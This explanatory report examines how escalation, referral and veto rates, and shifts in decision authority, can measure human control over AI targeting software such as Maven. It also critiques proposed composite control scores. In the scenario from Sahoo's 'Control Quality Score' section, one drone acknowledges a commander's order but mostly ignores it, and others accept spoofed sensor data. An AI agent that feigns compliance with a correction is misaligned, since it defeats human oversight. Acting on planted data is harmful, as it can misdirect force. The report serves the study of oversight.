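# Escalation, veto and decision authority as measures of human control over AI-supported military targeting

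## How is a strike decided when software recommends the targets?

Armed forces choose what to attack with the help of decision-support systems, which are software that informs or recommends a targeting decision but does not itself release a weapon. The software takes in drone video, satellite images, intercepted signals and written reports, picks out possible targets, and recommends them to a person. That person, or a commander further up, decides whether to strike. The best-known example is the Maven Smart System, which the US government owns and Palantir develops. According to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*, it began in 2017 as an attempt to apply machine learning to drone surveillance footage.

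Defence ministries that field such software usually stress that a human makes the final decision. This may well be true, but outsiders can't easily tell how much the human contributes. An officer who approves every recommendation may have received only good ones, or may have stopped checking. Attempts to tell the difference use three measures: how often cases go to a person or a higher commander, how often people refuse a recommendation, and how decision authority (the power to settle a question in practice, which can differ from the formal right to do so) shifts between software and people.

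Escalation, veto and decision authority all depend on where in the process a person can step in. In this report, the operator is the person who first reviews a recommendation. A veto is a human refusal of a recommendation before it takes effect. Escalation means that the software passes a case to a person, not that a war widens. A referral means that the operator passes the case on to a higher commander or a legal adviser.

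### One recommendation through the targeting cycle

Suppose a drone films a truck under some trees at the edge of a village, and the software labels the truck a rocket launcher. Armies divide the work that follows into different steps, though the work itself is much the same. American joint doctrine has a six-phase cycle that runs from the commander's objectives to the assessment of the strike, and a quicker sequence for unplanned targets: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess.

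Detection comes first. Tom's Hardware reports that in Palantir's public demonstrations, Maven draws on more than 150 data sources, and image-recognition models outline possible targets in yellow and friendly forces and no-strike zones in blue. The earliest possible veto is at this stage, when an operator who sees that a truck outlined in yellow is carrying drainpipes can dismiss the box. The software could also escalate the case by flagging the truck as uncertain for a person to check. But operators can't review a possible target that never appears on the screen, and it is hard for them to notice that a blue outline is missing. Whoever sets the confidence score at which a box appears has therefore decided many cases before an operator looks at the screen.

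Analysts then try to identify the truck. They compare the video with other sources, ask how long the truck has been there and who has come and gone, and look for signs of civilian use. The US standard is positive identification, roughly a reasonable certainty that the object is a legitimate military target. An analyst can reject the label, refer the case to a specialist intelligence cell, or ask for another pass by the drone. Asking for another pass is neither an approval nor a veto, but the truck may have gone by the time the drone returns.

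If the identification holds, the truck joins a queue of targets. Software can order the queue by the commander's stated priorities, how soon each target is likely to move, and which weapons are in reach. Maven's AI Asset Tasking Recommender helps with the weapons part by proposing a weapons platform and a munition for each target. A staff officer can take the truck off the list. Probably more often, a low-ranked target lapses because nobody gets to it in time, so the people in it are spared without anyone having refused the strike.

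Legal and collateral-damage review follows, at least when there is time for it. Staff check the location against a no-strike list of protected places such as hospitals, estimate how many civilians the blast would reach, and consider a smaller weapon or a different hour. The law they apply is international humanitarian law, and three of its rules matter most here:

- Distinction requires the parties to a conflict to tell combatants and military objectives apart from civilians and civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives.
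- Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated.
- Precautions in attack are the practical steps that planners and commanders owe: do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means that spare civilians, and call the attack off if it becomes apparent that it would be unlawful.

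Rules of engagement are orders that state when troops may use force and which level of command may authorise it. They can be stricter than the law, and many are secret. In *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, Firlej and Taeihagh (2020) studied US policy using only public documents, and they warn that classified rules of engagement may hold more detail on what operators have to do. In the case of the truck, the rules might let a brigade commander approve the strike if the estimate is zero civilian deaths, but require a general's approval if it is higher. Because such a referral is compulsory, it shows that the estimate exceeded a set limit and is poor evidence that the operator had any doubts. Legal advisers can object at this stage, but the commander ordinarily decides.

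The commander who holds the authority to strike can approve, refuse, wait, or refer the case to a superior. The commander mostly judges a summary made up of a label, a few images, a casualty estimate and a proposed weapon. Each came from an earlier step, and several may have come from the same software. The commander's approval is therefore an independent check on the label only if somebody goes back to the underlying video.

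People can stop a strike even after it is approved. A pilot who sees children near the truck can break off, and the duty to take precautions requires it if the attack would now cause excessive harm. With some guided weapons, the crew can steer the missile away in its last seconds. Analysts assess the damage afterwards, when it is too late to stop the strike, but if they find that the launcher survived, that may well lead to a new recommendation. Forces also have much more reason to examine what they hit than to find out whether a truck they spared was a launcher.

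Planned strikes can take days, but software shortens the cycle a great deal. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, director of the US agency that then oversaw Maven, told a Palantir conference in March 2026 that the system can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. Tom's Hardware also relays a claim that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, with roughly 20 people, matched the targeting output of a 2,000-person cell from the Iraq war. If 20 people had to review 1,000 recommendations every hour, each recommendation would get 72 seconds of one person's time, which would have to cover every human check between the yellow box and the approval. The two figures come from different settings, and there is no evidence that any unit works at that rate.

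### Decision support and autonomous weapons

In the truck's case, a machine recommends the target and people fire. An autonomous weapon, as the US defines it, can both select and engage targets without further human intervention once somebody has activated it.

In two incidents in the war in Ukraine, drones may have attacked without human guidance. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* reports a June 2026 claim that ten Ukrainian drones lost their communications link and then used onboard AI to find and attack Russian soldiers. In July, a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. Investigators found a processor and cameras in it but apparently no antenna, and Ukrainian air defence commanders concluded that it had guided itself. The evidence is thin in both cases. The first claim rests on a drone developer's account, and the second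 on an inference from wreckage.

Firlej and Taeihagh separate four functions of a weapon system: trigger, targeting, navigation and mobility. A precision-guided munition flies by itself and sometimes navigates by itself, but it does not choose its target. They classify a South Korean sentry gun made by Samsung as having motion detectors that find targets automatically and a trigger that is not autonomous. In effect, the sentry gun is a decision-support system attached to a firearm. Decision support and autonomous weapons are therefore different, but an army that already has the targeting software can move from one to the other just by connecting the software to the weapon and changing what happens when the operator does not respond.

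### Consent and the time-limited veto

For decades engineers have used a ten-level scale of automation that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978 in a study of remotely operated undersea vehicles. It runs from a human who does the whole job to a computer that does the whole job and decides whether to tell anyone. At level 5 the computer selects an action and carries it out only if the human approves. At level 6 it informs the human of the action it has selected and carries it out unless the human stops it, so the action goes ahead if the operator does not respond. The 1978 wording gave the human plenty of time to intervene at level 6. The version people now usually quote, which Sheridan published with Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens in 2000, gives the human a restricted time to veto.

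Level 5 requires the operator's consent before a strike, while level 6 lets the strike proceed unless the operator vetoes it within a set time. An operator who doesn't respond because they are overloaded, away from the desk or cut off by jamming therefore blocks the strike at level 5 and permits it at level 6, without having thought about the target in either case.

Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist and prominent campaigner against autonomous weapons, later drew up a shorter scale that covers only weapons. The two scales correspond roughly as follows.

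| Arrangement | Sharkey | Sheridan and Verplank (nearest) | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack | 1 | 1 | No strike |
| Software lists targets and a person chooses among them | 2 | 2 | No strike |
| Software selects a target and a person must approve | 3 | 5 | No strike |
| Software selects a target and a person has limited time to veto | 4 | 6 | Strike proceeds |
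| Software selects a target and attacks without a person | 5 | 7 to 10 | Strike proceeds |

Strictly speaking, a decision-support system belongs at levels 2 to 4 of the older scale, where the computer suggests an action and people carry it out. At level 5, the machine carries out the action once a person approves it. In practice, a click that sends coordinates straight to a gun crew is close to level 5.

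Sharkey rejects both the time-limited veto and his own level 3, in which a person must approve each target. He rejects level 3 because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. An operator with this bias may act on a wrong recommendation, or miss something because the machine did not flag it. If the bias is strong, operators will let through much the same strikes whether they are asked to consent or given a veto. Experiments are needed to measure how strong it is. Even if it is strong, requiring consent has the advantage that no strike goes ahead when the operator is absent or overwhelmed.

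The distinction between requiring consent and proceeding unless someone objects also applies to the steps before a strike is approved. A headquarters could require a commander's consent for every strike but keep a truck on its target list, labelled as a launcher, until somebody objects. The commander's consent would be genuine, but no analyst would have positively confirmed the target. Any description of human control therefore has to state what happens at each step if nobody responds, and official descriptions rarely do.

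Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that an operator's presence alone does not establish human oversight. They reviewed 240 documented testing practices with AI agents in mind, meaning programs that pursue a goal through many steps, choose their own sources and may delegate to other agents. They base their conclusion on the fact that such programs are harder for an operator to follow, leave less time to intervene and create more to supervise. They identify the ability to supervise such a system as a problem but do not assess it, because that would require studies with human subjects, which their review did not cover.

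### "Meaningful human control" and "appropriate levels of human judgment"

All this should secure what is usually called meaningful human control, which means that people can make informed, timely and effective choices over the use of force. Article 36, a small British organisation that works on the harm weapons cause, brought the phrase into the debate in 2013. In a paper on British policy that year, it called for meaningful human control over individual attacks. In later briefings for diplomats, it also asked that the people responsible know enough about the target area and about why the system suggested a given object, that a human take a positive action to start the attack, and that somebody be accountable for the result. Requiring a positive action rules out the time-limited veto. Requiring people to know why the system suggested an object is much more demanding, and a consent button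 alone does not meet that requirement.

The United States uses the term "judgment" instead of "control". Pentagon Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012, requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Firlej and Taeihagh explain that US officials find "control" misleading and too restrictive because it may suggest that a weapon needs constant human input. People can exercise judgment earlier, through design, testing, training and doctrine. Under the directive, a weapon that cannot complete an engagement in line with the operator's intentions should still break off or seek further human input, which this report counts as escalation.

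American diplomats have defended the choice by telling a UN expert group that an operator could control every aspect of a weapon and still exercise little judgment if he were "only reflexively pressing a button to approve strikes recommended by the weapon system". Sharkey makes the same complaint about level 3, though the US government opposes his conclusions. The argument also undermines any official's claim that human approval is sufficient proof of control.

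The American phrase is weak because the word "appropriate" has lacked a clear definition, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) points out. The directive also concerns weapon systems, so software that only gives a staff officer a list seems to fall outside it. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft that would put the phrase into law and cover military AI more broadly. Systems would have to allow human supervision, intervention and manual control, give controllers adequate monitoring data, and keep records of target selection data and logic. Those records would help anyone trying to count refusals. The draft is not law, and Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* reports that Congress is still working on a negotiated version of the bill.

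### Present use

Use of these systems is growing quickly. In September 2026 a senior Pentagon official said Maven had more than 100,000 users, up from about 50,000 in January, according to Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. Harper also quotes the department's chief digital and AI officer, who credits Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days in the war with Iran. An agreement of 1 October opened it to every Marine Corps command, including the reserves, according to Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*. On 25 June 2026 the Pentagon announced Agent Network, which builds on the same Palantir technology. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* lists predictive targeting among its first uses. AI agents are to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and give commanders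 options "within seconds". In the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, officials promise that the network does not autonomously select or strike targets and that commanders stay in charge of every decision. That would make it a decision-support system. It is less clear who will check the steps that come before a commander sees an option, or whether an item that no analyst has looked at can become an option. A defence intelligence security official with no direct part in the programme told Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) that tracking the performance of every agent across the department is a major challenge, and that governing all of them will be nearly impossible.

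## What do the three measures count, and who proposes them?

A check of the claim that commanders stay in charge of every decision could start with the software's log. A good log records each time the software issues a recommendation and each time somebody opens, approves, refuses or passes on that recommendation. All three measures are based on these entries. They need four definitions because a case can move upwards either when the software escalates it or when an operator refers it.

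| Measure | Numerator | Denominator | Log entries needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalation rate | Cases the software passes to a person | Cases the software handles | What the software did with every case, including those it dropped; its confidence; the threshold in force; who received the case |
| Referral rate | Cases operators pass to a commander or legal adviser | Cases operators review | Who referred the case and to whom; whether the rules required it; the outcome |
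| Veto rate | Recommendations that people refuse at a stated stage | Recommendations that people review at that stage | Who reviewed it and in what role; when they opened it; the decision and the reason |
| Authority shift | Cases that the software settles at a given step | Cases that reach the step. The shift is the later share minus the earlier one | What happens if nobody responds; software version and settings; who could have changed the result and whether anyone did |

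Every recommendation from a decision-support system eventually reaches a person, so an escalation rate is informative only if it counts the cases that the software diverts from the normal route, for example by sending them straight to a commander. The rate also depends on which denominator is chosen. Suppose the software scans 50,000 objects, drops 49,000 of them without human review and turns the other 1,000 into recommendations, of which it escalates 80. The escalation rate is then 8% of recommendations but 0.16% of objects scanned.

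Calculating a veto rate requires a log of when the software issued each recommendation and when someone opened it, because recommendations that lapse unopened belong in neither the numerator nor the denominator.

### A log of 1,000 recommendations

In a hypothetical unit, software issues 1,000 recommendations in a month. The software escalates 80 to a commander because their confidence scores are low, and the commander refuses 32. Operators review the other 920, and their approval is final. They refuse 46, approve 844 and refer 30 to the commander, who refuses 12.

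| Who decides | Cases | Approved | Refused | Passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commander, on cases the software escalates | 80 | 48 | 32 | 0 |
| Operators | 920 | 844 | 46 | 30 |
| Commander, on cases operators refer | 30 | 18 | 12 | 0 |
| Final outcome | 1,000 | 910 | 90 | |

The escalation rate is 8.0% (80 of 1,000) and the referral rate is 3.3% (30 of 920). The veto rate is 5.0% at the operator's stage (46 of 920) and 9.0% over all stages (90 of 1,000). Those are only two of the candidates. A spokesman could report any of these as "the veto rate" without getting the arithmetic wrong:

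- 4.6%, if he divides the operators' refusals by everything the software issued (46 of 1,000).
- 5.0%, if he divides them by what the operators reviewed (46 of 920).
- 5.2%, if he leaves out the cases that operators referred (46 of 890).
- 6.3%, if he follows the operators' cases to the end and adds the commander's refusals of their referrals (58 of 920).
- 9.0%, if he counts every refusal by anyone (90 of 1,000).
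- 40%, if he means the commander (44 of 110).

The commander's veto rate is so high because the commander only sees cases that the software or an operator has already singled out. Suppose new orders require the commander to countersign the operators' 844 approvals as well, and the commander signs them all. The commander has now reviewed 954 recommendations and refused 44, or 4.6%. The same strikes go ahead and the commander has done more reviewing, but the commander's veto rate has fallen by almost nine-tenths.

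The veto rate over all stages is 9.0% under either set of orders, so it is the better rate for comparing units with different procedures. It is a poor guide to what the operators are doing, since 44 of the 90 refusals are the commander's. A unit should publish both rates, along with the raw counts. Otherwise, a fall from 9.0% one month to 5.0% the next may mean only that the rate was calculated differently. Even a properly labelled veto rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many recommendations were wrong.

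Authority shift is the hardest of the four to extract from a log. Suppose that next month somebody changes the confidence threshold and the software escalates 20 cases instead of 80. Operators now review 980 cases and again refer 30 to the commander, who decides 50 cases instead of 110, or 5% of the total instead of 11%. The new threshold has moved 60 decisions from the commander to the operators, though nobody has changed the orders on who may approve what.

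A shift in authority from people to software is harder to see, because a person signed off all 1,000 cases in both months and the software's share is formally zero. To find one, an analyst has to check how operators reached their approvals. If operators approved 600 of the 1,000 recommendations without opening the source video, the analyst might class those 600 as decided by the software. If the number rises to 700 the next month, authority has shifted by ten percentage points by this rule. The rule is debatable, because an operator who has watched the same truck live for an hour doesn't need to open the clip.

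### Override records in civil life

Researchers have tried only some of these ideas on people. Both composite scores described below have only been proposed. A NATO group's draft requirements still have blanks where the numbers should go, and the August 2026 study proposing that armies record rejections included no tests with operators. The measures that have been used on people come from civil settings and from human factors, the study of how people work with machines.

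*Common Metrics to Benchmark Human-Machine Teams (HMT)* (2020), a review of such measures, lists "intervention frequency", also called the intervention rate, which is how often an operator interacts with the machine. A veto rate is narrower because it counts only refusals, while intervention frequency also includes an operator's requests for more detail. The review describes most of its human metrics as well established by earlier studies.

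Override records have a legal origin too. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets strict conditions on decisions made by a machine alone that have legal or similarly significant effects on somebody, such as the refusal of a loan. In April 2019 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection in the UK, wrote that a decision does not fall outside Article 22 just because a human has "rubber-stamped" it. On that view, a company can't avoid the conditions by having an employee click "confirm" on every output. Parliament has since added Article 22A to the UK's version of the GDPR. As the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* explains, a decision counts as solely automated under this article if no human took a meaningful part in it.

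Companies therefore need some way to prove that their reviewers take a meaningful part. The ICO's *Human review* guidance tells them to log when reviewers override the AI's decisions, and why. If a bank's reviewers have never overridden a loan decision in 50,000 cases, the bank will struggle to convince an auditor that they were reviewing the decisions. However, the ICO sets no minimum override rate. It also says reviewers should have a manageable caseload, proper training, independence, and enough standing to influence senior decisions, none of which an override rate can measure. Under the guidance, companies should also record what reviewers considered in reaching a final decision, which seems to cover agreements as well as overrides.

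The ICO also suggests "mystery shopping" exercises, in which testers deliberately give reviewers misleading information to check whether the reviewers' input is meaningful. This is similar to seeding errors, where testers insert a recommendation they know is wrong to see whether the reviewer rejects it. A company can use such tests to learn something about a reviewer who has had no real errors to catch.

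These records are much easier to use in civil offices than in a targeting cell. A bank can reverse a loan decision after a complaint, and the applicant usually knows there was a decision to complain about. A fatal strike can't be reversed, and the person it kills can't learn of the decision afterwards and complain. A headquarters also can't always keep its reviewers' caseload manageable during a battle.

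### NATO's search for metrics

NATO's researchers first asked what a person needs to be in control, and only later how to measure it. *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, by Boardman and McNeish, draws on four years of work by a NATO research group called HFM-330. Its working description of human control resembles the usual one of informed and timely choices, but covers any effect of an AI system, not only the use of force. An earlier NATO team had identified six dimensions of control, all matters of degree: freedom of choice, ability to change the system's behaviour, time to decide, understanding of the situation, understanding of the system, and ability to predict what it will do.

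HFM-330 turned the dimensions into sample requirements that a defence ministry could adapt when it buys a system. For the time dimension, the system must give a trained person "sufficient time" to understand the situation, predict the system's behaviour, decide and act. "Sufficient time" is in square brackets because each project has to supply its own figure and acceptance test. Boardman and McNeish expect many of the tests to need users in a live or simulated setting. They also define a requirement as unambiguous and "testable or measurable", and by that standard the drafts are not yet requirements. It's hard to see how the group could have filled in the blanks, though, since a number of seconds that suits missile defence would make no sense for a strike that staff plan over several days.

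A veto rate covers only a small part of these six dimensions. In the invented log, the 46 refusals show that operators could stop a strike and sometimes did, but not whether they had enough time for the other 874 cases or understood why the software had picked those targets. Boardman and McNeish report that delegates at UN talks on autonomous weapons now speak of "nominal human control", where a human is present mainly to satisfy policy or take the blame, and has little or no power over the result. Operators with only nominal control could still refuse a few strikes every month.

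Boardman and McNeish presented their paper at a symposium whose executive summary still called for "robust evaluation metrics" for meaningful human control, so NATO evidently did not think it had them. HFM-330's final report, NATO's *Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems*, followed in December 2025. According to Nordic Defence Sector's *NATO report on human control in military AI*, it identifies 17 possible methods, which range from design guidelines to metrics for situational awareness. Those metrics measure what operators know. For example, an experimenter might pause an exercise and ask an operator where the nearest civilians are. A wrong answer is a warning sign even if the operator has refused many recommendations.

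Another approach is to ask people whether they feel in control. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023) proposes doing this in laboratory trials, with questionnaires and interviews, and asking team members afterwards whether they found the team's decisions ethically appropriate. The trials are meant to find moral failures before the system leaves the laboratory. The weakness is that somebody who trusts the software may feel fully in control while approving everything it recommends.

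It would therefore help to know whether people's sense of control matches their behaviour. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) investigated this in partially automated driving, using regressions to relate behavioural measures to participants' own scores. Participants reported a greater sense of control in a mode where they shared the steering with the car. They liked being able to override the car and disliked it when the car applied force against their intentions. The study is a useful model for a military trial, but a driver can feel a wrong turn of the wheel at once, while an officer who approves a wrong target may never find out.

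### A call to record rejections

In their August 2026 study of testing for agentic command systems, Richard and colleagues make the most direct case for counting refusals in a military setting. Under the heading "When approval becomes a rubber stamp", they describe an invented scene in which software keeps reallocating tasks as the status of units changes. How many items each officer has to monitor depends on how fast the software produces them, whatever the size of the staff, and officers have the least time to intervene when operations are most intense. Approval rates rise when the software becomes more reliable, but also when approving becomes routine. Richard and colleagues therefore call it essential to measure how often operators reject recommendations and to document their reasons.

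Richard and colleagues also argue that when operators approve almost everything, the system has effectively taken over the decision. That seems too strong. Approval rates also rise when the software improves, as they point out, so a very low veto rate doesn't by itself prove that authority has shifted.

The reasons for refusals are probably more useful than the refusal rate. If the operators in the invented log gave specific grounds for their 46 refusals, such as a load of drainpipes or a bus that had stopped next to the truck, they were evidently examining the targets. That is much harder to tell if they chose "other" from a menu every time. But reasons for refusal cover only 90 of the 1,000 cases. To learn anything about the 910 approvals, the unit would also have to record what reviewers looked at before approving.

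Richard and colleagues also think that testers must define a baseline for these systems' performance before they can assess how well people supervise them. Without a baseline, nobody can say how far an operator ought to rely on a system. Agents that retain memories between missions may have no fixed baseline, since their behaviour can change without any declared update. An operator's veto rate could then be 5% in both March and June even though the software became much worse in between.

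### The Control Quality Score

*The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes measuring human control with a single number, the Control Quality Score (CQS), instead of several rates. A command post would calculate it continuously during a mission with AI agents. The score is the lowest of six metrics, each on a scale from 0 to 1: CQS = min(n1, n2, n3, n4, n5, n6). The last column of the table gives the six metrics' values 28 minutes into an invented mission.

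| Metric | What it measures | How to calculate it | Alert below | At 28 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n1, interpretation | Whether agents understand instructions as the operator meant them | 1 − average distance between intended and actual meaning | 0.7 | 0.91 |
| n2, correction | How much behaviour changes after an order to change it | (actual change ÷ intended change) ÷ target ratio, at most 1 | 0.6 | 0.67 |
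| n3, belief | Largest gap between an agent's confidence and the operator's on any key assessment | 1 − gap ÷ maximum gap, at least 0 | 0.6 | 0.58 |
| n4, irreversibility | How much of the budget for irreversible actions is left | 1 − amount used ÷ budget, at least 0 | 0.3 | 0.71 |
| n5, synchronisation | How recently agents and operator exchanged a status update | 1 − time since update ÷ maximum time, at least 0 | 0.5 | 0.80 |
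| n6, coherence | Whether the group of agents still works as one | Share of agents that respond and behave consistently | 0.7 | 1.00 |

Above 0.8, the mission continues as normal. Between 0.6 and 0.8, the commander gets more checkpoints. Between 0.4 and 0.6, the agents may take only reversible actions. Between 0.2 and 0.4, they need explicit authorisation for each action, and below 0.2 they revert to a predefined safe behaviour. Software outside the agents enforces these limits so an agent can't reason its way around them.

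In Sahoo's scenario, eight surveillance drones watch a river crossing. The score begins at 0.92. After 23 minutes, an enemy feeds in false sensor data that suggests a valuable target, three drones accept it, and the score drops to 0.64. At 28 minutes, the commander orders the drones to disregard the target. Two of the three comply. The third acknowledges the order but moves only 40% of its sensor time away from the area. The score becomes min(0.91, 0.67, 0.58, 0.71, 0.80, 1.0) = 0.58, and the drones may now take only reversible actions. Taking the minimum is deliberately cautious, since the average of the six numbers, 0.78, would have left the drones with more freedom.

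The scenario has some internal problems. The score is a minimum, so its fall to 0.58 reflects only the lowest value, which is the gap in beliefs. Sahoo attributes the fall to the half-obeyed order and argues that the score captured the compound effect of two failures. But if the drone had obeyed completely and n2 had been 1, the score would still have been 0.58, unless obeying had also narrowed the gap. The drone's 40% compliance is also below the 60% that Sahoo would require before certifying a system for moderate corrections. Yet dividing 0.4 by a target of 0.6 gives 0.67, which is above the alert line of 0.6, so n2 would not trigger an alert even though the drone mostly ignored an order. The score later recovers to 0.86, even though n4 had already fallen to 0.71 and can't rise unless somebody enlarges or resets the budget.

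These problems may well be fixable. Sahoo acknowledges that the metrics need empirical calibration and that researchers still have to study the load on operators. The scenario involved no operators, and its numbers are invented.

A bigger limitation for this report is that the score measures how the machine responds to correction and doesn't count refusals. An inattentive operator could even improve the score, because if they adopt the software's confidence in every target, the gap in beliefs is zero and n3 is a perfect 1. Sahoo also proposes that the system issue "control probes", which are small, inconsequential corrections that an agent can't distinguish from routine commands. They are the counterpart of seeded errors, but they test the machine's obedience, not the human's attention.

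Still, the correction metric, which measures whether the software's behaviour changes after a refusal, would reveal a problem that a veto rate misses. Suppose an analyst rejects a truck as a target, but an hour later the software recommends it again under a new track number and another operator approves it. The truck is destroyed, and the log shows one veto and one approval. The correction score would be very low. Armies that count vetoes would do well to check whether refused targets are recommended again.

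Sahoo also raises the possibility that an enemy could lower the score by feeding the system odd data, so that the drones restrict themselves and the mission fails without anyone firing at them. One proposed defence is to vary the thresholds at random within approved limits, but this might also make the system harder for its own commanders to predict.

### A weighted score for cyber weapons

Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, propose a different composite. They score a state's control over a cyber weapon on five dimensions and add them up with weights:

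Control = 0.25 × Understand + 0.25 × Predict + 0.30 × Override + 0.10 × Time + 0.10 × Audit

Each dimension runs from 0 to 1. Override is 0 if nobody can abort the operation, 0.5 if aborting needs a channel that may be unavailable, and 1 if a designated operator can abort at any moment. An operation can therefore score 1 on override even if the operator never uses that power. For Volt Typhoon, a Chinese intrusion into American infrastructure, the scores are 0.70, 0.65, 0.61, 0.70 and 0.70 in the order of the formula, for a total of 0.66, the highest of the eleven real operations assessed.

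Nayak and colleagues set a pass mark that rises with the probability that the target is civilian. It is 0.875 at 85% and 0.98 for a wholly civilian target. All eleven operations fail. The calculation assumes that the military advantage must be at least 15 times the harm, a ratio they concede no court has adopted.

Adding scores lets a strength in one area make up for a weakness in another. Nayak and colleagues give the example of a system with a perfect score on everything except Override, where it gets 0.60. Its total of 0.88 passes the 0.875 threshold, even though the means of stopping it are poor. Under the minimum rule, its score would be 0.60. They therefore require a check of each dimension as well as the total, which is close to the minimum rule. Their definition of an autonomous cyber weapon excludes any system in which a human authorises each action against each target, so it would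 exclude most targeting software that armies now use.

The weights are illustrative. Nayak and colleagues designed a panel of 8 to 15 experts to set better ones but did not convene it. They did have three instances of a large language model score the cases independently, to test whether the scoring instructions were clear. The three sets of scores were close, and they put all eleven operations even further below the pass mark than the paper had. The one system that the paper had passed, a hypothetical and well-governed defensive AI, also failed, with scores of 0.80 to 0.82 instead of 0.91. Nayak and colleagues therefore accept that whether any deployable system could pass is an open question. Instances of the same model are likely to share errors, so their agreement is weak evidence that human experts would agree.

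## What can a veto rate show?

Calculating a veto rate requires only a count of refusals and a count of reviews, not weights or expert panels. But the number of refusals depends on the software as well as the operator.

### One equation, three unknowns

Suppose that operators approve or refuse every recommendation, with no referrals, and that somebody can establish afterwards which recommendations were wrong. Let p be the share of recommendations that are wrong, h the share of the wrong ones that operators refuse, and f the share of the right ones that operators refuse. Refusals of wrong recommendations then make up p × h of all recommendations, and refusals of right ones make up (1 − p) × f. Adding the two gives the veto rate, v:

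v = p·h + (1 − p)·f

A log normally provides only the veto rate, v. The three unknowns can't be determined from v alone, because many different combinations of software and operator produce the same rate.

If a system makes 1,000 recommendations with p = 10%, 100 are wrong and 900 are right. A careful operator with h = 60% and f = 2% refuses 60 of the wrong ones and 18 of the right ones. The veto rate is therefore 7.8%, and 40 wrong recommendations go through. An operator who refuses 7.8% of recommendations at random, without looking at any of them, also refuses about 78, but only about 8 of those are wrong, so about 92 wrong recommendations go through.

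Next month the veto rate falls to about 3.2%. Perhaps the developers improved the software, so p is now 2%. The same careful operator then refuses 12 of the 20 wrong recommendations and about 20 of the 980 right ones. Or perhaps the software has not changed and the operator is paying less attention, so h has dropped to 20% and f to 1.3%. This operator refuses 20 of the 100 wrong recommendations and about 12 of the 900 right ones. There are about 32 refusals either way, but the number of wrong recommendations approved falls from 40 to 8 in the first case and doubles to 80 in the second.

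| Situation | p | h | f | Refused | Wrong targets approved | Refusals that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful operator | 10% | 60% | 2% | 78 | 40 | 77% |
| Random refusals | 10% | 7.8% | 7.8% | 78 | 92 | 10% |
| Better software, same careful operator | 2% | 60% | 2% | 32 | 8 | 38% |
| Same software, inattentive operator | 10% | 20% | 1.3% | 32 | 80 | 63% |

The last column is p·h ÷ v, which epidemiologists call the positive predictive value; *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives the formula for medical tests. Checking only the refusals would mislead an inspector, because the inattentive operator's refusals are correct more often (63%) than those of the careful operator with good software (38%). The careful operator sees very few wrong recommendations but still occasionally refuses one of the 980 right ones. Checking a sample of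 approvals would work much better, since 8.3% of the inattentive operator's approvals are wrong, compared with 0.8% of the careful operator's.

Hospital data show that two veto rates can be nearly equal even when most of the vetoes are appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other. Prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, doses and drug combinations, and a doctor who overrides a warning is in effect vetoing the software's advice. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviews 23 studies of such overrides. In one study, clinicians overrode 77.4% of drug-allergy alerts and 78.0% of kidney-related alerts. Expert reviewers judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate, but only 12% of the kidney ones. If the overrides they checked were typical, clinicians wrongly dismissed about 6 of every 100 allergy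 alerts and about 69 of every 100 kidney alerts.

### Solving for the error rate

Epidemiologists meet the same equation when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, explain the usual solution, which is to rearrange it:

p = (v − f) ÷ (h − f)

An army that knew h and f could therefore calculate the software's error rate, p, from the veto rate. For the careful operator, this gives (0.078 − 0.02) ÷ (0.60 − 0.02) = 0.10, which is the correct value. For the operator who refuses at random, h equals f, so the denominator is zero and p cannot be calculated. That operator's veto rate is 7.8% whether the software is always right or always wrong.

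Even when researchers have estimates of h and f, the answer can be very uncertain. Edwards and colleagues give the example of a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV. Correcting for the test's errors lowers the estimate to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, which is larger than the estimate. Most of the uncertainty arises because the study that validated the test included only 32 people without HIV.

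An army would have to measure h and f in a large trial in which the examiners already know the right answers. The results would also have to be what Edwards and colleagues call "transportable", meaning that they still hold outside the trial. An h measured on a quiet afternoon at a training centre probably won't hold on a night with 300 recommendations. An army with a trustworthy h already knows how often its operators catch wrong targets, so the veto rate mainly helps it to learn about the software.

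In theory, a study can do without known answers if several operators review the same recommendations. With two operators, the log gives three independent numbers (how often both refuse, how often only the first does, and how often only the second does), but there are five unknowns: p and each operator's h and f. *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test* makes the same count for two medical tests. With three operators, there are seven numbers and seven unknowns, and the equations have a usable solution if the operators do better than chance.

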